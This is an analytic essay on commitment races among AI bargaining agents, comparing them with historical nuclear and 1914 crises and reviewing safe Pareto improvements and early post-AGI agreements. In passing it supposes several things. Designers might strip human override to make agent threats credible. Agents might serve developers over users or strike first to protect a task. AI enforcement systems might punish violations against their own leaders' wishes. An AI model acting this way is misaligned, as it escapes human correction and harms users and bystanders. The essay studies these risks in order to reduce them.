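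In the post's example, each side demands 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus another half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent, so a small disagreement destroys only 6 percent of the pie. Without the extra penalty, a player could demand 70 percent at no risk, in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30.

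Larger disagreements are much more destructive. If both sides demand *d* percent under the same rule, each ends up with 200 − 3*d* percent. Each side would get 20 percent if both demanded 60 percent, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, and nothing if both demanded two-thirds.

The proposal's author began to doubt it within days. On 13 April, the author put the chance that it works at 75 percent, because an agent might imagine its rival accurately enough to be swayed by the rival's threats before committing. On 16 April, the author described a "potentially fatal flaw": an agent might do better by giving way to rivals that had committed without knowing it would give way. If agents reason this way, blind and stubborn commitment is again the winning strategy, and agents again have an incentive to race to commit. The author now claims only that graded penalties can keep a small overlap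 from becoming a disaster, which the arithmetic supports.

### How AI agents differ from states

Seven differences affect whether the experience of states applies to AI agents.

| Feature | Historical case | Danger for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of action | Mobilization in July 1914 | Grows |
| Readable code or checkable promises | Perimeter, which was kept secret | Depends on design, and could shrink |
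| Many copies making the same error | NORAD's false attack of November 1979 | Grows |
| Who drafts the commitment | The German General Staff; Strategic Air Command | Depends on design |
| Whether a person can intervene | Kennedy and the rule for a lost U-2 | Depends on design |
| Fear of death | Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 | Unclear; some dangers grow and others shrink |
| Cost of revising a policy | The German eastern plan dropped in 1913 | Shrinks, unless the policy is locked |

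Speed is the clearest reason for concern. Diplomats in 1914 had days and officers at NORAD had minutes, but programs can react to each other in fractions of a second. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while high-frequency trading programs were active. Later studies found that the programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, though they did not cause it. A temporary halt in trading interrupted the fall, but rival states, and perhaps their AI agents, have no authority above them that can impose such a halt.

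Letting AI agents read each other's code could remove some of the secrecy that made Perimeter and the German attack on Liège so dangerous. In open-source game theory, each player submits a program that can inspect the other's before acting, which gives a more direct view of the other side's intentions than any government has. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), a player can then commit to "cooperate if and only if I can verify that you will cooperate".

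It is hard for agents to rely on reading each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analyzing the code proved so fragile that the most successful programs ignored it. This may be becoming less of a problem, since *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that language models can now write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. But the short programs in these games are much easier to inspect than the models that write them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also notes that agents that can simulate each other may cooperate more but may gain new ways to threaten each other.

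Comparing independent sources helped in the false alarms, but this safeguard is weaker when the sources are copies of one model. Copies that receive the same misleading data would probably agree with each other, as NORAD's displays did in November 1979, and their agreement would prove little. Copies that bargain with each other will clash every time if they all demand 7 out of 10, and never if they all demand half. A company that deploys one model to millions of users therefore makes a single choice with very large effects.

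That company may also have interests of its own. Snyder found that war plans could serve the officers who drafted them, and an AI agent's commitments could serve its developer more than its user. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a possible "arms race" in the commitments that rival firms' assistants make and can carry out. A firm whose assistants win negotiations by refusing to budge may attract customers, while other people bear much of the harm from the resulting deadlocks. This danger is manageable if the user can see and approve the terms, which German chancellors could not do with the plan to attack Liège.

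A person who can intervene can correct a bad commitment. Kennedy set aside the agreed reprisal for a lost U-2, and officers repeatedly rejected false warnings. A person could keep this role with AI agents, but a designer who wants the agents' threats to be believed has a reason to remove it. Even if the person stays, they may have no time to act, or may have only the agent's own summary to go on.

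Payne suggested that language models may lack the fear that restrained leaders during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. An agent with backups might risk a conflict that would terrify a president. But fear also drives preemptive attacks, so an agent that does not mind being switched off, or that can be restored afterwards, has less reason to strike first in self-defense. It might still strike first to protect its task if it cares a great deal about completing it.

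Software is usually much easier to revise than a war plan. This should reduce lock-in, but it also makes an agent's promises less believable, because its owner can replace the program after the other side has inspected it. To gain credibility, the owner may make the program impossible to change.

Agents can also get stuck on a course of action without a binding commitment. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes language-model agents that settle on one interpretation early in a long task and follow it to the end. This is a fault in reasoning rather than a binding commitment, but an agent that made binding promises based on its first interpretation would have both problems.

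### A fallback for when commitments clash

Even if agents cannot be stopped from making incompatible commitments, they might agree in advance on a less destructive way to resolve the resulting conflict. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off and may leave some better off, however they would otherwise have bargained. For instance, two sides might agree to honor the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat between champions as a possible precedent.

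DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, build the fallback into the programs that bargain. In a simplified form, each program works like this:

1. It checks whether the other program has a fallback too. If not, it acts on its original commitment.
2. If both have one, it works out what their original commitments would produce together.
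3. If the result wastes nothing, both programs carry it out.
4. If the commitments clash, the programs compare the sets of outcomes that each would accept instead. They choose from the overlap, or let the clash go ahead if there is none.

Suppose two sides are dividing 10 units, neither can claim more than 7, and both have committed to claiming 7. Without a fallback, each loses 20. In any deal that uses all 10 units, each side would get at least 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, neither side has a reason to refuse a fallback that guarantees both of them at least 3. The clash might then waste 4 of the 10 units, but neither side would lose 20.

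The proof does not guarantee an even split because a rival could have had 3 by giving way, so offering it 3 does not reward it for clashing but offering it 5 would. The value of the guaranteed fallback also depends on the limit of 7. If a side could claim all 10 units, its rival's worst deal would be 0, so the fallback would be worth only 0, though that is still far better than −20.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

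- Both sides know what every outcome is worth to each of them, so neither can bluff about its strength.
- Each can verify the other's program, including how it would have responded to commitments that nobody made.
- They choose their programs independently. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the main argument may survive if one side moves first, but has not fully checked this.
- Neither expects the other to punish it for offering a fallback. The published procedure makes part of its offer unconditionally, which the Center on Long-Term Risk says invites exploitation and needs to be fixed.
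- The fallback does not lead either side to make larger demands.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy, as the division of 10 shows. Let *p* again be the chance that the rival has committed to 7. With a fallback worth 3, an agent gets 7 − 4*p* on average by committing and 5 − 2*p* by waiting. Committing is therefore better unless the rival is certain to have committed, so an agent that used to wait now has a reason to risk committing.

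| Arrangement | How often each side commits to 7 | Average result for each side |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 8 percent | 4.84 |
| Fallback, with behavior unchanged | 8 percent | 4.99 |
| Fallback, with both sides exploiting it | Always | 3.00 |

The fallback is therefore safe for any given pair of commitments, but it can make both sides worse off if they choose their commitments with it in mind. Critics of limited nuclear options similarly feared that a less terrible war would tempt a president to start one. The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering requiring each agent to demand only what it would have demanded had it known the other would refuse the fallback. It has not settled whether this requirement is necessary or how to verify it. Even in the last row of the table, the fallback could be worth having for bystanders, because it would spare them the collision.

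Parties that cannot read each other's programs may still be able to use promises that others can check afterwards by watching what happens. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies such promises, which courts or damage to reputation can enforce. In its main example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. Instead of sending their navies, they write their choices on paper, reveal them at the same time, and carry out the action they agreed on for that combination. Since the game on paper is a scaled copy of the real one, each side should play it the same way, but with better results.

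*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets the parties make payments. In one version of Chicken, players lose 9 each if both dare and gain 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, it gains 5 and the other gains 1. One player can also concede, which gives it nothing and the other player 8, so it would never do this on its own. By using that option and sharing the gain, the players can turn every payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5. If both dare, they then lose 2 each instead of 9, and nobody does worse than before.

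This method can't fix the division of 10 by itself. The 5–5 and 7–3 splits already use everything available, so any rule of this kind that improves the clash must make someone worse off in one of those splits. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that outsiders can help in such cases by buying a contract whose value depends on how the game on paper turns out. This brings in outside money, but someone must trust both players enough to buy the contract.

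### The case for agreeing early

Committing early can be reasonable. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals are possible only while the parties don't know who will end up better off. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) Similarly, a homeowner can insure a house against lightning only before lightning strikes it.

In Forethought's main example, the United States and China each have a 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take nearly all future resources. The winner would get 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each side values every tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer an agreement that gives them 5,000 each.

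The gains shrink as the uncertainty fades. If one side's chance of winning rises to 90 percent, its gamble is worth about 4,000 units, and it would still accept an even split. At 95 percent the gamble is worth about 6,300, and it would refuse. The example also depends heavily on how much the two sides dislike risk. A government that valued the 10,000th unit as much as the first would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and turn down an even split from the start.

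An agreement made before a shift in power could address the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described, which Germany faced with Russia in 1914, but only if something could still enforce it afterwards. Forethought suggests that the parties could grow at the same pace, so that neither becomes able to break away, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the terms. Each might also install AI systems that punish violations even when its own leaders would rather not. Forethought compares these systems to "Dead Hand" but expects them to be less crude, because they could answer a small violation with a small response. They would still have to tell a real violation from a false signal, and each side would have to verify systems that the other might have built to deceive it.

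People might also bind themselves before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought notes that most Russians who received vouchers for state property in the 1990s quickly sold them for trivial sums. It suggests limiting how much anyone can sign away, and voiding agreements that later turn out to have been unwise when they were made. Expiry dates would also help, as would reviews like the one the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for after 30 years. But the stronger party can demand better terms at renewal, and both parties may race to strengthen their positions as the date approaches.

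These agreements differ from the commitments in a race because both parties see the terms before either is bound. Two AIs that each secretly lock in a demand for 60 percent know less about each other's commitments than two governments that sign the same treaty, even if all of them act on the same day. The danger Kokotajlo describes comes from committing blindly, which parties can avoid by seeing the terms first as well as by waiting.

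### Design lessons and what they cost

A commitment should have a narrow trigger that both sides can check, such as a missed payment or an attack that has already happened. An agent that acts on a forecast of its rival's intentions repeats the error of launch on warning. However, a narrow trigger lets the rival safely do anything just short of it. A company would have to tolerate small violations or use a separate, milder response to deter them.

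The terms of a commitment should be visible and mean the same thing to everyone. *When Agents Lie* found that some language models treat an announcement as binding while others treat it as non-binding. The resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. A shared format would prevent some of these misunderstandings by stating whether a promise is binding, for how long, and who can release the agent from it. Publishing the terms makes a sound commitment more credible, but it also exposes a weak one, and the agent can no longer keep a rival uncertain about how far it can go.

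Graded responses limit the damage when two commitments overlap slightly or someone triggers one by mistake. They are less credible when the rival can tolerate the first step. They also give little protection against a large clash, such as two agents each demanding 60 percent, so a cap on what an agent may demand is a useful addition. The cap gives up some bargaining power but makes the worst case less bad.

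An owner's power to cancel an agent's commitment reduces its credibility less than one might expect when a clash would be very bad. Suppose an agent has locked in a demand for 7. If its rival also demands 7, the rival gets 7 if the owner cancels and loses 20 if not. If the rival gives way, it gets 3. It should therefore demand 7 only if it thinks the chance of cancellation is above 85 percent. If a clash meant only no deal, that threshold would fall to 43 percent, so the power to cancel weakens a threat much more in ordinary commerce.

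The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent that always withdraws its demand when it meets an incompatible one invites rivals to make large demands. So the owner should not have to cancel a commitment merely because a rival refuses to yield, but should be able to cancel if the trigger was false or circumstances have changed. A rival may then fake evidence of an error, so someone has to check it, which takes time.

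Designers can provide that time by delaying when a commitment takes effect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests enforced pauses when the behavior of interacting systems passes certain limits. For bargaining agents, the delay would have to be longer than the time each needs to verify the other's commitment. Two agents that had both demanded 60 percent would then discover the clash before either was bound. They would still have to decide who gives way, but an agent would lose most of the advantage of committing first.
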